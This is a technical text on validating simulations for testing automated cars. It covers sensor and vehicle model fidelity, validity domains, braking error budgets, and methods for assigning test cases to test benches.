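The test object can also be unrealistic. The companies in *In the Driver's Seat* often shrink a neural network before it goes into the car by storing its numbers less precisely, removing connections or training a smaller network to imitate it. They then repeat the simulation tests, because the smaller network may make different mistakes. Any SiL results from the original network are for software that customers won't use.

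Simulated road users need to react if the automated car's behaviour would change theirs. In the cut-in, the other driver moves first, so a scripted path is enough for the car in front, but not for a car behind. Suppose a car follows 20 metres behind the automated car, both at 30 metres per second, and the automated car slows to 20 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared. A follower scripted to hold its speed hits the automated car 2.8 seconds after braking starts. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes equally hard to the same speed ends up 10 metres behind.

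Scripted traffic can therefore produce collisions that would not happen on the road. Some benchmarks account for this in their scoring. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed that rebuilds recorded drives as simulations, does not penalize the tested car when a faster vehicle hits it from behind. But under this rule, a system that brakes hard for no reason would also go unpenalized. Catapult prefers reactive traffic, partly because an automated car must not force others out of the way, and partly because a car that never expects anyone to give way moves slowly and blocks traffic. The drawback is that a good model of a human driver is almost as complicated as the system under test.

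Traffic models also differ in resolution. Schütt and colleagues list four grades, which treat traffic as a fluid, as particles without individual properties, as single vehicles with their own behaviour, or as vehicles made up of separate parts. Scenario tests usually use the last two. Modelling each road user as a single unit may be too coarse for pedestrians, whose posture and head direction show their intentions. A camera network that predicts whether someone will step into the road might use these cues, but a planner that receives only positions cannot.

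The road and the weather affect both what the sensors detect and how the car moves, but a simulator may handle these effects in separate programs. It can show rain on the camera lens while the tyre model still uses the grip of dry asphalt. The test then combines a degraded camera image with dry-road braking, which never happens on a real road.

### Grades of sensor and vehicle models

Models of the sensors and of the car's motion come in several grades. The names below are common, but authors draw the boundaries between the grades differently.

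| Model | What it reproduces | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal sensor model | Exact positions and speeds of all objects in the field of view, sometimes leaving out hidden ones | Missed objects, false detections and measurement errors | Very little computing |
| Statistical (phenomenological) sensor model | Typical errors at realistic rates | The physical cause of an error, and so often its timing | Little computing, but measurements from the real sensor |
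| Physical sensor model | Raw signals such as images, laser points or radar echoes | Materials and effects that the virtual world lacks | Heavy computing and a detailed virtual world |
| Point mass | Position, speed and braking distance | Turning, tyre slip and shifts of weight | Almost nothing |
| Single-track model | Steering, with the two wheels of each axle merged into one | Body roll and differences between left and right wheels | Very little computing and few parameters |
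| Double-track model | Four wheels, and the shift of weight between them | Details of the suspension | Little computing, but detailed tyre data |
| Multibody model | Body, wheels and suspension as connected moving parts | Effects that nobody has measured, such as a dirty patch of road | Small time steps and dozens of parameters |

*Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) recommends the statistical grade as the best compromise for checking which areas around the car the sensors cover. This grade is less suitable for the cut-in. Suppose the real radar loses 2% of objects, and the model drops each object at random with the same probability in each of its ten cycles per second. The system has 0.3 seconds, or three cycles, to detect the other car. The chance that the model misses it in all three is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But the merged echo of a car and a lorry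 can last for seconds, so the real radar may miss the car twenty times in a row. A test using this model would therefore pass a system that crashes, even though the model's error rate is correct.

Physical models can reproduce the merged echo because they calculate how the radar waves travel and reflect, usually by tracing rays through the virtual scene. This takes a lot of computation, and *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) questions whether every scenario needs it. Modelling only the strongest effects saves time. The merging of echoes is irrelevant to a cut-in on an empty road, but it may decide the result when a lorry is alongside. Some models were also slow to become available. According to *EDGAR* (2023), which describes a research vehicle and its digital copy, detailed radar simulation existed only as stand-alone developments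 at the time, and no open-source driving simulator had a microphone model, so a test in one could not cover an ambulance siren.

Simple models can save less time than one might expect. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators with ones that use a simpler vehicle model and, in some cases, perfect object data. Tests in the simpler simulators ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast, perhaps because the driving software takes the same time in both.

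For camera images, "photorealistic" is a poor specification. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Tong and Zhao, 2025) compared 2,126 pairs of real and synthetic images of the same scenes and examined which parts of each image determined the network's output. This revealed differences that comparing the outputs alone had missed. For example, a network might choose the same steering angle for both images but follow the lane marking in the real one and the edge of a shadow in the synthetic one. A synthetic image without the shadow might then produce a different steering angle. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applies the idea to three networks with fixed parameters, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. An image may be faithful enough for one network but not for another, and this may change when developers retrain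 a network.

A better specification therefore refers to the function that uses the data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites the proposal that simulated sensor data should make the driving function behave as real data would. By this standard, a small error in a car's colour does not matter if the system brakes at the same moment, but a half-metre error in its position matters if it delays the braking.

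Vehicle models need much less computation than physical sensor models. *A Library of Lower Fidelity Dynamics Models (LFDMs) For On-Road Vehicle Dynamics* (Unjhawala et al., 2024) simulates about 300,000 vehicles in real time on a graphics processor. At that rate, simulating the car's motion in all 10,000 test cases of the cut-in catalogue, at 30 seconds each, would take about one second. Even a detailed multibody model can run faster than real time on a laptop processor. Finding the right parameters is harder than running the model, since a detailed tyre model needs measurements that manufacturers often don't have or don't share.

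Single-track models vary in quality. The simplest, the kinematic bicycle model, assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point, while better ones include tyres that slip sideways. *SceneFactory* (2026) trained two driving networks in identical conditions except for the vehicle model. One used a kinematic bicycle model and the other a physics-based vehicle with suspension and sideways slip. The network trained with the bicycle model completed all its drives with that model but only 47.3% with the physics-based vehicle. The other completed 99.5% with the bicycle model, though it steered too much. Although the experiment concerned training, a developer who had tested the first network only with the bicycle model would have seen a perfect score.

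### Validity domains

A model's validity domain is the set of conditions in which it is known to be accurate enough. Steimle and colleagues illustrate this with invented acceleration limits. Their single-track model is valid up to 3 m/s² laterally and 6 m/s² longitudinally (braking and accelerating), while their double-track model is valid up to 8 m/s² both laterally and longitudinally.

The cut-in requirement allows braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, so the single-track model just suffices if the car stays in its lane. But the system may change lanes instead. If the car moves 3.5 metres sideways in a smooth curve that takes T seconds, the highest lateral acceleration is 2π × 3.5 / T². A four-second lane change needs only 1.4 metres per second squared. A 2.5-second lane change needs 3.5 metres per second squared, which is outside the model's validity domain, so the result is unreliable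 even if the car avoids the collision. Since engineers can't know in advance what the system will do, they also have to compare the recorded accelerations with the validity domain after the run.

Separate limits for braking and lateral acceleration do not cover braking and steering at once. Both use the tyre's limited grip, so a model that is accurate when braking at 6 m/s² and when cornering at 3 m/s² may be wrong when the two are combined. The limits also depend on the road. If dry asphalt allows about 10 m/s², a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² uses 30% of the grip. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it uses 60%, and the tyres behave differently. A validity domain that specifies accelerations is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the road surface.

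Sensor simulations have validity domains too. When Steimle and colleagues wrote, there were accepted ways to determine the domain for some vehicle models but hardly any for sensor models, so experts had to judge it. For simulations built from recorded drives, one limit is the distance from the recording car's path. *AETHER* measures how realistic the images are, and how well planners detect objects in them, both on that path and 3 metres beside it, which is about the distance a car moves sideways in a lane change.

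*Virtual Validation of an Automated Lane-Keeping System* (2021), a study from Graz in the journal *Electronics*, shows how expanding the ODD affects these requirements. The system keeps a car in its lane and follows the car ahead on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The standard ODD excludes sharp steering, and the extended ODD adds construction zones where the lane shifts sideways. The researchers built one simulation with a single-track model for the standard ODD and another with the commercial multibody model CarMaker for the extended one, then ran both simulations in both situations.

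In the standard scenario, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one. The two simulations produced almost the same lane position and steering, with a small difference in speed. In the construction zone, the positions still differed by at most 10 centimetres, but the steering commands clearly differed. The researchers concluded that the single-track model was unsuitable for the extended ODD. They added that the positions would have differed much more if the system had not slowed down for the zone.

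The small difference in position understates how much the two models differ, because the system corrects its own errors. If the simulated car responds differently to the steering wheel, the controller turns the wheel further. Whether 10 centimetres matters depends on the claim being tested. A car 1.9 metres wide centred in a 2.6-metre lane has 35 centimetres on each side, so a 10-centimetre difference is acceptable if the car otherwise stays near the middle. The results would not support a claim about how hard the steering motor has to work. The study has one scenario for each ODD and no measurements from a real car, so it shows that the models disagree but not that CarMaker was right.

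Both simulations used the same sensor models, since a lane shift does not make the lane markings harder to detect in an idealised model. Adding rain would have affected every element. The study's virtual motorway had unnecessary fidelity, since it was a detailed three-dimensional scene but the sensor models used only object lists and points along the lane markings.

### Which simplifications matter most

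*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2024) provides a comparison with a real car, which the Graz study lacks. The team at the Technical University of Munich had recorded a lap by its driverless race car at Monza in June 2023. The car reached speeds of up to 267 km/h and, because air pressed it onto the road, lateral accelerations of up to 15 metres per second squared. The researchers then had the same control software drive the same lap in simulation, changing only the vehicle model. They repeated the lap 30 times with each model because small variations in computing time made every run slightly different. The whole study took more than 550 runs.

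The researchers' most detailed model has 14 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways its parts can move. Each of the other models leaves out one feature or changes one parameter. They compared the largest distance between the simulated car and its planned line with the value from the real lap.

| Change to the detailed model | Average error in the largest deviation from the line |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.1 m |
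| No delay in steering, throttle and brakes | About 0.1 m |
| No shift of weight between the wheels | About 0.2 m |
| Simplified tyres, or a single-track model | 0.3 to 0.4 m, more than 40% |

Almost all the models predicted smaller deviations than the real car had, which gives false confidence. Only a model with 10% less tyre grip tended to predict larger ones.

In a second experiment, Sagmeister and colleagues drove the lap at different speeds. They had no real laps at those speeds, so they used the detailed model as the reference. Most errors grew steeply as the car approached the limits of its tyres, but leaving out the delay had as large an effect in gentle driving as in fast driving. Near the limit, a 10% error in grip had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification. They therefore advise against single-track models and models with the simplest tyres, recommend always including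 the delays, and consider correct parameters more important than a complete set of physical effects.

The researchers did not have the tyre data, so they adjusted the parameters of a road tyre until the simulation matched the recorded data. The 0.1-metre error is therefore partly a result of this adjustment and might be larger on a new track. There was also only one real lap. The controller is designed to cope with disturbances, so a less robust one might react more strongly to a poor model.

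The results are consistent with the Graz study, in which a single-track model was good enough for a motorway at 60 km/h. Cars on highways rarely come near the limits of their tyres, where most simplifications cause the largest errors. The delay matters even well below those limits, so it probably deserves more attention than the suspension for the cut-in, while grip matters again in an emergency stop.

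Later work supports this ranking. Musiu, Iacovacci and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing*, found that the pure delay before the steering and brakes respond was the most significant part of these actuators' behaviour. A flat road was too coarse, so the team added banked curves and later a complete three-dimensional surface. Their simulation needs time steps of 1 millisecond. With steps of 1.2 milliseconds, it ran well at high speed but oscillated at low speed, so a model that works on the straight may fail in the pit lane.

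*DynLimit* (2026), a benchmark for driving near the limits, concludes that vehicle, actuator and simulation settings are part of the measurement. Without knowing them, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better controller or a car that is easier to control.

### An error budget for braking

A requirement such as "the brake model must be realistic" cannot be tested, but engineers can derive a numerical one from the test's safety margin. Suppose the automated car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary car, starts braking 30 metres away, and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared in simulation. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres, so it stops with a margin of 5 metres.

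The real car decelerates at only 7 metres per second squared and needs 28.6 metres to stop. Its brakes also respond 0.1 seconds later than the simulated ones, which adds another 2.0 metres. Together, the errors add 5.6 metres, which is more than the margin, and the car hits the obstacle at 2.8 metres per second, about 10 km/h.

Either error alone would have been harmless. If one team checks the brake model and another checks the timing, each can correctly report that its error is within the 5-metre margin. Engineers therefore have to divide the margin before anyone checks the models. They might allow 2 metres for the brake model and 1 metre for the timing, and keep 2 metres for everything else, such as errors in the measured distance or a slight downhill slope.

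With an allowance of 2 metres, the real car may need up to 27 metres to stop, which corresponds to a deceleration of 20² / (2 × 27) = 7.41 metres per second squared. The brake model may therefore overestimate the deceleration by at most 0.59 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, an allowance of 1 metre permits a timing error of 0.05 seconds. The simulation above is outside both tolerances. A 10% drop in grip, as in the racing study, would also exceed the 2-metre allowance, since it lengthens the stopping distance by 2.8 metres.

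The tolerances depend strongly on speed, because the braking error grows with the square of speed and the timing error grows only in proportion to speed. The table keeps the same allowances of 2 metres and 1 metre.

| Closing speed | Extra distance at 7 instead of 8 m/s² | Extra distance from a 0.1 s delay | Lowest permitted real deceleration if the model has 8 m/s² | Permitted timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
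| 10 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.0 m | 6.1 m/s² | 0.10 s |
| 20 m/s | 3.6 m | 2.0 m | 7.4 m/s² | 0.05 s |
| 36.1 m/s (130 km/h) | 11.6 m | 3.6 m | 7.8 m/s² | 0.028 s |

In a cut-in with a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the delay matters slightly more than the brakes. For a stationary obstacle on a fast highway, the brakes matter far more than the delay, and the brake model has to be accurate to about 2.4%. A brake model that meets its tolerance at 72 km/h may be too inaccurate at 130 km/h, so speed belongs in its validity domain.

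A missing delay and a brake model that is always too strong each cause an error with the same sign in every run, so the two errors have to be added in full. Engineers sometimes combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 4.1 metres here and leave the margin intact, but that method suits random errors, which partly cancel out.

Errors in the other direction are less dangerous. If the simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the real one at 8, the simulation only raises false alarms, about obstacles between 25.0 and 28.6 metres away. The manufacturer can therefore set a looser tolerance on that side and write the whole requirement for the simulation as follows:

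*For stops from up to 20 metres per second on dry asphalt, the simulated deceleration is at most 0.5 metres per second squared higher and at most 1 metre per second squared lower than the measured one, and the simulated brakes respond no more than 0.05 seconds earlier than the real ones.*

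## Choosing a test bench for each test case

A written tolerance, such as the one for the brakes, lets engineers judge whether a simulation is good enough for a given test. But a manufacturer usually has several benches, each of which can run different models, and has to decide where to run each of thousands of test cases. When Steimle and colleagues wrote in 2021, experts mostly did this by hand, picking the simulation models, running the test and comparing graphs from the simulation with graphs from test drives. This is too slow for 10,000 test cases and produces little objective evidence that the experts chose well.

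Benches with very different abilities share the label "HiL", so sorting test cases by test method would be quicker but doesn't work. For example, "the HiL bench" is too vague a destination for every test of the finished computer.

### Why "HiL" is too coarse a label

Steimle and colleagues' HiL bench tests the car's driving computer and simulates the rest. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) also uses "HiL" for a scale model of a truck that reverses towards a loading dock in low sunlight. Steimle's bench can test whether the computer responds in time, but not whether glare blinds a camera. The scale model can test the effect of glare, but it can't show how a 40-tonne truck stops.

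Benches that test the same kind of hardware also differ. *Eine Methode für die Zuordnung von Testfällen für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (Schuldt, Menzel and Maurer, 2015) notes that some HiL benches test a single computer and simulate the messages from all the others, while other benches connect several real computers. A fault in the communication between two computers can show up only on a bench that has both.

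The same bench can give good or bad results depending on its configuration. If Steimle and colleagues' HiL bench had three radar models and two traffic models in addition to its two vehicle models, it would have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 configurations, all labelled "HiL". A cut-in that needs only gentle braking might run properly on all twelve, while a hard lane change might run properly only on the six with the better vehicle model.

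Steimle and colleagues therefore assign each test case to a test bench configuration. The test method still helps rule out benches, since no SiL bench can test a physical computer.

### Describing a bench element by element

To compare configurations, engineers need a common way to describe them. Steimle and colleagues looked at the two extremes, a real car on a real road and a test in which everything is simulated, and identified ten functions that any bench in between has to supply. Each element that supplies one of these functions is real, emulated or simulated. Some earlier classifications had only "real" and "simulated", which left no category for emulated elements such as an inflatable car. The table describes two of their example benches in this way.

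| Function | HiL bench | Test vehicle on a proving ground |
|---|---|---|
| Test object | Real: final computer with final software | Real: the same computer and software |
| Vehicle motion | Simulated: a single-track and a double-track model | Emulated: an earlier car model |
| Sensors for the surroundings | Simulated: one radar and one camera model | Emulated: pre-production sensors |
| Sensors for the car's own position | Simulated | Emulated: pre-production sensors |
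| Radio links to other cars and the roadside | Simulated | Emulated |
| Rest of the car | Simulated | Emulated: an earlier car model |
| Driver or user | Simulated | Real |
| Other road users | Simulated | Real |
| Road and fixed objects | Simulated | Real |
| Weather and light | Simulated | Real |

Steimle and colleagues draw each test bench as a radar chart with ten spokes, with "simulated" as the innermost position and "real" as the outermost. Engineers can divide a spoke further, for example into radar and camera, and one spoke can hold several kinds of element, such as a real car and an inflatable one.

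The three categories are only names and do not rank the elements, although the chart suggests that the outer positions are better. A pre-production radar may differ more from the final radar than a carefully measured radar model does. The classification therefore needs further data on each element, including its interfaces, validity domain, cost per hour and computing time. Ideally, developers record these data in machine-readable form while they build the element.

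### The eight steps

Steimle and colleagues build an eight-step method on this classification and work through it with a cut-in. The test object is the final computer with the software of a level 3 highway system. The automated car drives at 120 km/h and another car passes it at 130 km/h. At the start, the other car's rear bumper is 3 metres behind the automated car's front bumper. When the gap reaches 20 metres, after about 8.3 seconds, the other car changes into the automated car's lane. The test passes if the automated car never touches anything. Because the other car is faster, the gap keeps growing, and the engineers expect only slight braking.

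**Step 1 is to find the benches that can run the test object.** The company has a SiL bench, the HiL bench and the test vehicle. The SiL bench cannot run the test object because it has no connection for a physical computer.

In **step 2**, the engineers compare validity domains. They predict how the test will go and work out which conditions each element has to cover. Here they expect the car to brake at up to 2 m/s², accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² and have a lateral acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s². The single-track model is valid up to 3 m/s² sideways and 6 m/s² lengthwise, and the double-track model up to 8 m/s² in both directions, so both qualify. All other elements in the example also qualify.

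In the third step, the engineers combine the remaining elements in every way that works. Some combinations are impossible, such as a real car on a simulated road, and others fail because the interfaces don't match. The engineers also have to consider errors that can arise from connecting elements that are accurate on their own. For example, a delay of 0.05 seconds in the data exchange between two models uses up the whole timing tolerance from the earlier example of braking at 20 metres per second. Steimle and colleagues assume no such effects in their example, which leaves three configurations: the HiL bench with the single-track model, the HiL bench with the double-track model, and the test vehicle.

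**Step 4: calculate the costs.** Each element e gets a cost value K(e,c) for each criterion c, such as time or money. The engineers weight the criteria with factors a(c) and add them up:

K(e) = Σ a(c) · K(e,c), summed over all criteria, with Σ a(c) = 1.

The cost of a configuration is the sum over its elements:

K(configuration) = Σ K(e), summed over all elements in the configuration.

Suppose time and money each have a weight of 0.5. If the double-track model scores 3 for time and 1 for money, its cost is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If the single-track model scores 1 for both, its cost is 1. Adding 2 for the rest of the HiL bench gives a total of 4 with the double-track model and 3 with the single-track model. Steimle and colleagues use the same totals, and 8 for the test vehicle, but they set all three by judgement and leave open whether formulas or experts should supply such numbers.

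**Step 5: pick the cheapest valid configuration.** This is the one with the smallest K, so the HiL bench with the single-track model.

**Step 6: run the test case.**

**Step 7: check whether any element left its validity domain.** A program can do this during the run or afterwards from the recorded data. If every element stayed inside its domain, the result is valid and the method ends.

**Step 8: otherwise, correct the prediction.** The engineers replace the expected conditions with those that actually occurred, and go back to step 2.

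If nothing is left after step 1 or step 3, the method stops. Someone then has to build a new model or improve an old one, which the method does not cover.

The cost formula overstates the cost of track tests when engineers plan a whole catalogue but choose a bench separately for each test case. Steimle and colleagues calculate a configuration's cost once and reuse it as long as the criteria and weights stay the same, but the cost of a track test depends on how many others run on the same day. If preparing the track takes two hours and each run takes ten minutes, a single test takes 130 minutes, while thirty tests in a row take 420 minutes, or 14 minutes each.

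### A swerve that voids a pass

In the example, the automated car changes lanes instead of braking as expected, and its lateral acceleration reaches 3.5 m/s². The single-track model is valid only up to 3 m/s², so the result cannot count as evidence, even if the car touches nothing and so meets the test's only criterion. A report that lists only passes and failures would still show a pass.

The engineers raise the required lateral acceleration range from 0.5 to 3.5 m/s² and repeat the steps. Step 2 now eliminates the single-track model. The HiL bench with the double-track model costs 4 and the test vehicle 8, so they rerun the test on the HiL bench. Every element stays inside its domain, and the result is valid. If the bench had offered only the single-track model, the engineers would have had to take the test vehicle to the track.

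An excess of 0.5 m/s² may be harmless, but it could also change the test result. Simple single-track models treat the tyres as linear, so the sideways force keeps growing in proportion to the tyre's slip angle, whereas the force from real tyres levels off. In the 2.5-second lane change calculated earlier, which also reaches 3.5 m/s², the car is drifting sideways at 2.8 metres per second halfway through. If the real tyres then supply 10% less force than the model while the car straightens up, the car ends up nearly 20 centimetres further over than in the simulation and is still drifting at 0.28 metres per second. The driving software would correct some of this, but the invalid model cannot show how much. With a guard rail or another car alongside, the size of that correction could decide whether the car passes the test or crashes.

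The same rule applies to failures, because a collision outside the model's domain may be a false alarm.

A void run can still be informative. The software decided to swerve before the lateral acceleration reached the limit, so the invalid model probably did not cause that decision. Swerving hard away from a car that is already pulling ahead is odd, and the criterion "touches nothing" is too weak to catch it.

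Always starting with the cheapest configuration can also cost more overall. Suppose the cost values are money and p is the share of runs in which the car leaves the single-track model's domain. Starting with the cheap model then costs 3 + 4p per test case on average, because each of these runs is void and must be repeated with the double-track model at a cost of 4. Starting with the double-track model costs 4, so the cheap model saves money only if p is below 25%. If the car swerves out of the domain in 3,000 of 10,000 test cases, starting with the cheap model costs 42,000 instead of 40,000. Steimle and colleagues considered planning for every extreme reaction in step 2, but this conflicts with their aim of using no more detail than necessary. A compromise is to run a few hundred test cases first, count the void runs and then choose the starting model for the rest.

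### Validity as a condition

Schuldt and colleagues' method of 2015 has much in common with the later one. It describes each test method by seven functions, draws them on the same kind of chart, and already includes the "emulated" category. Test cases get charts too, showing what they need. The main difference is in the choice between methods, for which Schuldt and colleagues use a weighted sum:

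G = Σ a(n) · Σ k(i,n), with Σ a(n) = 1.

Here a(n) is the weight of function n, and k(i,n) is its rating when the bench supplies it in form i (simulated, emulated or real). The ratings cover both model quality and operating costs, so validity becomes one part of the total score. Schuldt's 2017 dissertation first rules out test methods that do not fit the test case, but its evaluation function still includes model quality. Steimle and colleagues object that validity has to be a precondition.

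A calculation with the three configurations from the cut-in supports them. Suppose engineers rate the expected error of each configuration from 0 to 10 for two test cases. The first is the cut-in with gentle braking, which both vehicle models can handle. The second is an emergency stop at 9 m/s², which is outside the validity domain of both models. Assume the test vehicle's brakes match those of the new car.

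| Configuration | Cost | Error rating, gentle braking | Error rating, emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL, single-track model | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| HiL, double-track model | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Test vehicle | 8 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.4 for error and 0.6 for cost, the totals for gentle braking are 2.6 for the single-track model, 2.8 for the double-track model and 5.2 for the test vehicle. The single-track model has the lowest total and is the right choice. For the emergency stop, the totals are 5.0, 4.0 and 5.2, so the engineers would use the double-track model and get a result that they couldn't use as evidence. Raising the error weight to 0.7 correctly assigns the emergency stop to the test vehicle, but it also assigns gentle braking to the double-track model, which costs more without any benefit to the test. No error weight selects the right bench for both cases, because gentle braking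 needs a weight below 0.5 and the emergency stop needs one above 0.57.

Both choices are correct if the engineers first remove the invalid configurations and then take the cheapest of the rest. A company can trade money for time by paying for a faster bench, but neither can compensate for a missing validity domain, so many cheap invalid runs cannot replace one valid run.

Models rarely become useless at a sharp limit. A single-track model, for example, is hardly worse at 3.01 m/s² than at 2.99. The limit should come from the error that the test case can tolerate, as in the braking example, so a test with a wide margin can have a wider validity domain. The cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary, but engineers set it before they know the result, whereas a weighted sum can hide the same decision in its weights.

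Weights are more appropriate for deciding which results to look at first. *WM-Cov* (2026) describes a method for tests in world models, neural networks that generate traffic in response to the tested car's actions. Each generated run has a validity label, and a collision counts as safety evidence only if it is plausible, replayable and relevant to the system. The method also uses a weighted score that includes risk and realism to choose runs within a limited budget. This is reasonable if the label has already excluded the implausible runs. Otherwise, a severe crash with a car that appears from nowhere could rank above a realistic near miss.

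*Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (2020), by Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues, bases its advice on experience instead of a formula. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the American motoring organisation AAA ran six scenarios with the university's automated car, involving pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. They compared four ways of testing: a closed track with real road users, a closed track with dummies, a closed track with simulated road users mixed in, and pure simulation. Their eight criteria included realism, cost, test safety and the need for access to the system's internals. They made twelve recommendations and advised using a mixture of the four.

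An engineer with a few dozen test cases may find such advice more useful than a cost formula, especially since it is based on actual tests, while Steimle and colleagues illustrate their method only with invented numbers. But the advice doesn't cover how to choose between two simulations, and realism is again one of several criteria.

Steimle and colleagues also discuss a third approach, by Böde and colleagues (2018), who calculate the cheapest split between simulated tests and test drives for a required level of confidence. The simulations check the driving function, and the drives check the simulation models. The calculation assumes a fixed cost per simulation and per drive and does not specify a test bench, so it can help plan a budget but not choose a bench for an individual test case.

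### What was missing in 2021

The eight steps depend on validity domains. In 2021, experts still had to judge most of these domains because accepted metrics existed only for some vehicle models. Steimle and colleagues knew of no work on metrics for emulated elements such as inflatable cars. If step 2 were automated and applied strictly, it would have to reject every element without an objective domain, which would leave very few. The method makes the experts' judgements explicit but not more accurate.

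Experts also make the prediction in step 2 and assess what happens when elements are connected. If an expert sets the single-track model's limit at 4 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², the swerve passes the check in step 7 and nobody repeats the test.

### Design contracts

*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle et al., 2024) proposes writing validity domains as design contracts, an idea from software engineering. A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A describes the conditions in which a component will work and the guarantee G describes what it then delivers. For a simulation model, A contains the operating conditions and G contains the accuracy.

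A test case gets a contract as well. Its assumption contains the conditions that will occur in the scenario, and its guarantee contains the accuracy that the pass/fail criterion needs. A set-up s is good enough for a test case t if its contract "refines" the test case's contract:

A(s) ⊇ A(t) and G(s) ⊆ G(t).

The set-up must cover the conditions of the test and be at least as accurate as the test requires. Suppose the single-track model's contract assumes a lateral acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and guarantees the car's position to within 0.3 metres. If the cut-in involves up to 0.5 m/s² and needs the position to within 0.5 metres, the model fits. It does not fit the swerve, because 3.5 m/s² exceeds the contract's limit. A program can check this without an expert.

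Most set-ups contain several models, so their contracts have to be combined. For two models the result is

C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined guarantee is that both models meet their individual guarantees. The combined assumption is weaker than A₁ and A₂ together, because one model's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption. For example, a radar model may be accurate only if it receives the car's position to within 0.5 metres. If the vehicle model guarantees the position to within 0.3 metres, nobody has to check that condition separately.

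The calculation also works in reverse. If the contracts of the test case and all models but one are known, a program can derive what the missing model must achieve. In the earlier error budget, a missing brake delay model would have to stay within the tolerance of 0.05 seconds. A company can give that number to a developer who knows nothing about the test case.

If several set-ups fit, Braun and colleagues choose the one that needs the least computing, which corresponds to step 5. They also turn each contract into a monitor, a small program that compares the recorded values with the assumptions and guarantees. In the swerve, the monitor would report the lateral acceleration and when it passed 3 m/s². This automates step 7, but a monitor detects only violations of conditions in the contract. If the contract for a tyre model does not mention rain, the monitor will not report a violation when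 the model is used for a wet road.

The proposal covers how to write down and combine validity domains, but not how to find them. Someone still has to establish that the single-track model is accurate to 0.3 metres. Braun and colleagues also assume that connecting models has no side effects, so the coupling problem remains. Learned components would need contracts with probabilities, and a domain with gaps, such as a model that is accurate at 1 and 3 m/s² but not at 2, is hard to express. Every model and test case needs its own contract, which is a lot of work for a large library. The proposal is limited to simulations, and Braun and colleagues had not yet tried it on production models.

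### Allocation by operating conditions

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues extend the ODD into a machine-readable template, with about 300 configurable entries, that describes both what a test case needs and what a bench can do. They add four ratings, from low to high, to the usual ODD entries such as weather and road type: how well the bench protects people, how complex a test it can handle, how faithfully it reproduces the surroundings, and how close the test object is to the final product. A program compares the two descriptions entry by entry to find suitable benches. It does not choose between them, because the template leaves out cost, which is not a safety question.

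The researchers' example is a camera at a loading dock that has to detect people behind a reversing truck. The simulator CARLA does not reproduce lens glare reliably, but a simple comparison would approve it for every daylight test because it can place the sun anywhere in the sky. The researchers therefore lower its rating for the test object from medium to low whenever the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a critical direction. For a test with low sun, the program rejects CARLA and accepts the bench with the scale model truck.

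A fidelity rating of "medium" alone would be as coarse as the label "HiL", but tying it to the sun's position gives it a simple validity domain. However, the researchers set the angles themselves. The comparison is also crude because it checks only whether the required number is at or below the bench's number. A bench rated for 40 °C would pass for a test at −30 °C, and Skoglund and colleagues name temperature as a case the method does not yet handle.

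This work was part of SUNRISE, a European research project on assessing automated vehicles. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the project's framework includes a way to allocate scenarios to test environments. In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) tried the framework on the docking truck. They ran 200 starting positions in CARLA and also ran 17 of them, mostly extreme ones, with a 1:14 scale truck. The framework lets engineers move scenarios to another bench if gaps or doubts appear, much as in step 8.

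They also repeated the docking from one position, 50 times in simulation and 10 times with the model truck. The simulated truck stopped on average 27 centimetres from the planned point lengthwise. The model truck was 0.3 centimetres off, or about 4 centimetres at full size. The researchers suggest that the full-size simulated truck needs a longer distance to brake because it has more momentum. Sideways, the two benches agreed fairly well, with errors of about 20 and 25 centimetres after scaling. A bench that suits glare tests may therefore be less suitable for testing stopping distance. Neither bench used a real full-size truck, so the comparison does not show which one is closer to reality.

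*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) states that test results have value in a safety case only if the developer also documents the validation of the tools and models behind them, from the scenario database to the dummies used on the test track. The paper does not cover how to carry out that validation.

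## Dividing tests between fast and detailed simulators

The eight-step method picks the cheapest valid set-up for each test case, provided someone knows the validity domain of each model. Developers who search for failures use programs that generate thousands of scenarios, but they have limited computing time and don't know in advance which scenarios a simple model simulates correctly. In the lane-change tests that Sorokin and colleagues ran for *SimFusion*, one test took about 80 seconds in a fast simulator and 320 seconds in a detailed one, so a computer can complete about 540 fast tests or 135 detailed ones in twelve hours.

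### False alarms and missed failures

A fast simulator simplifies the car's motion and often the sensors, so it can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, which is a failure that the detailed simulator does not confirm, or it can miss a failure that the detailed simulator finds in the same scenario. For example, a lidar may detect a pedestrian half a second late. A fast simulator that supplies exact positions leaves out this delay, so the car stops in time and the test passes.

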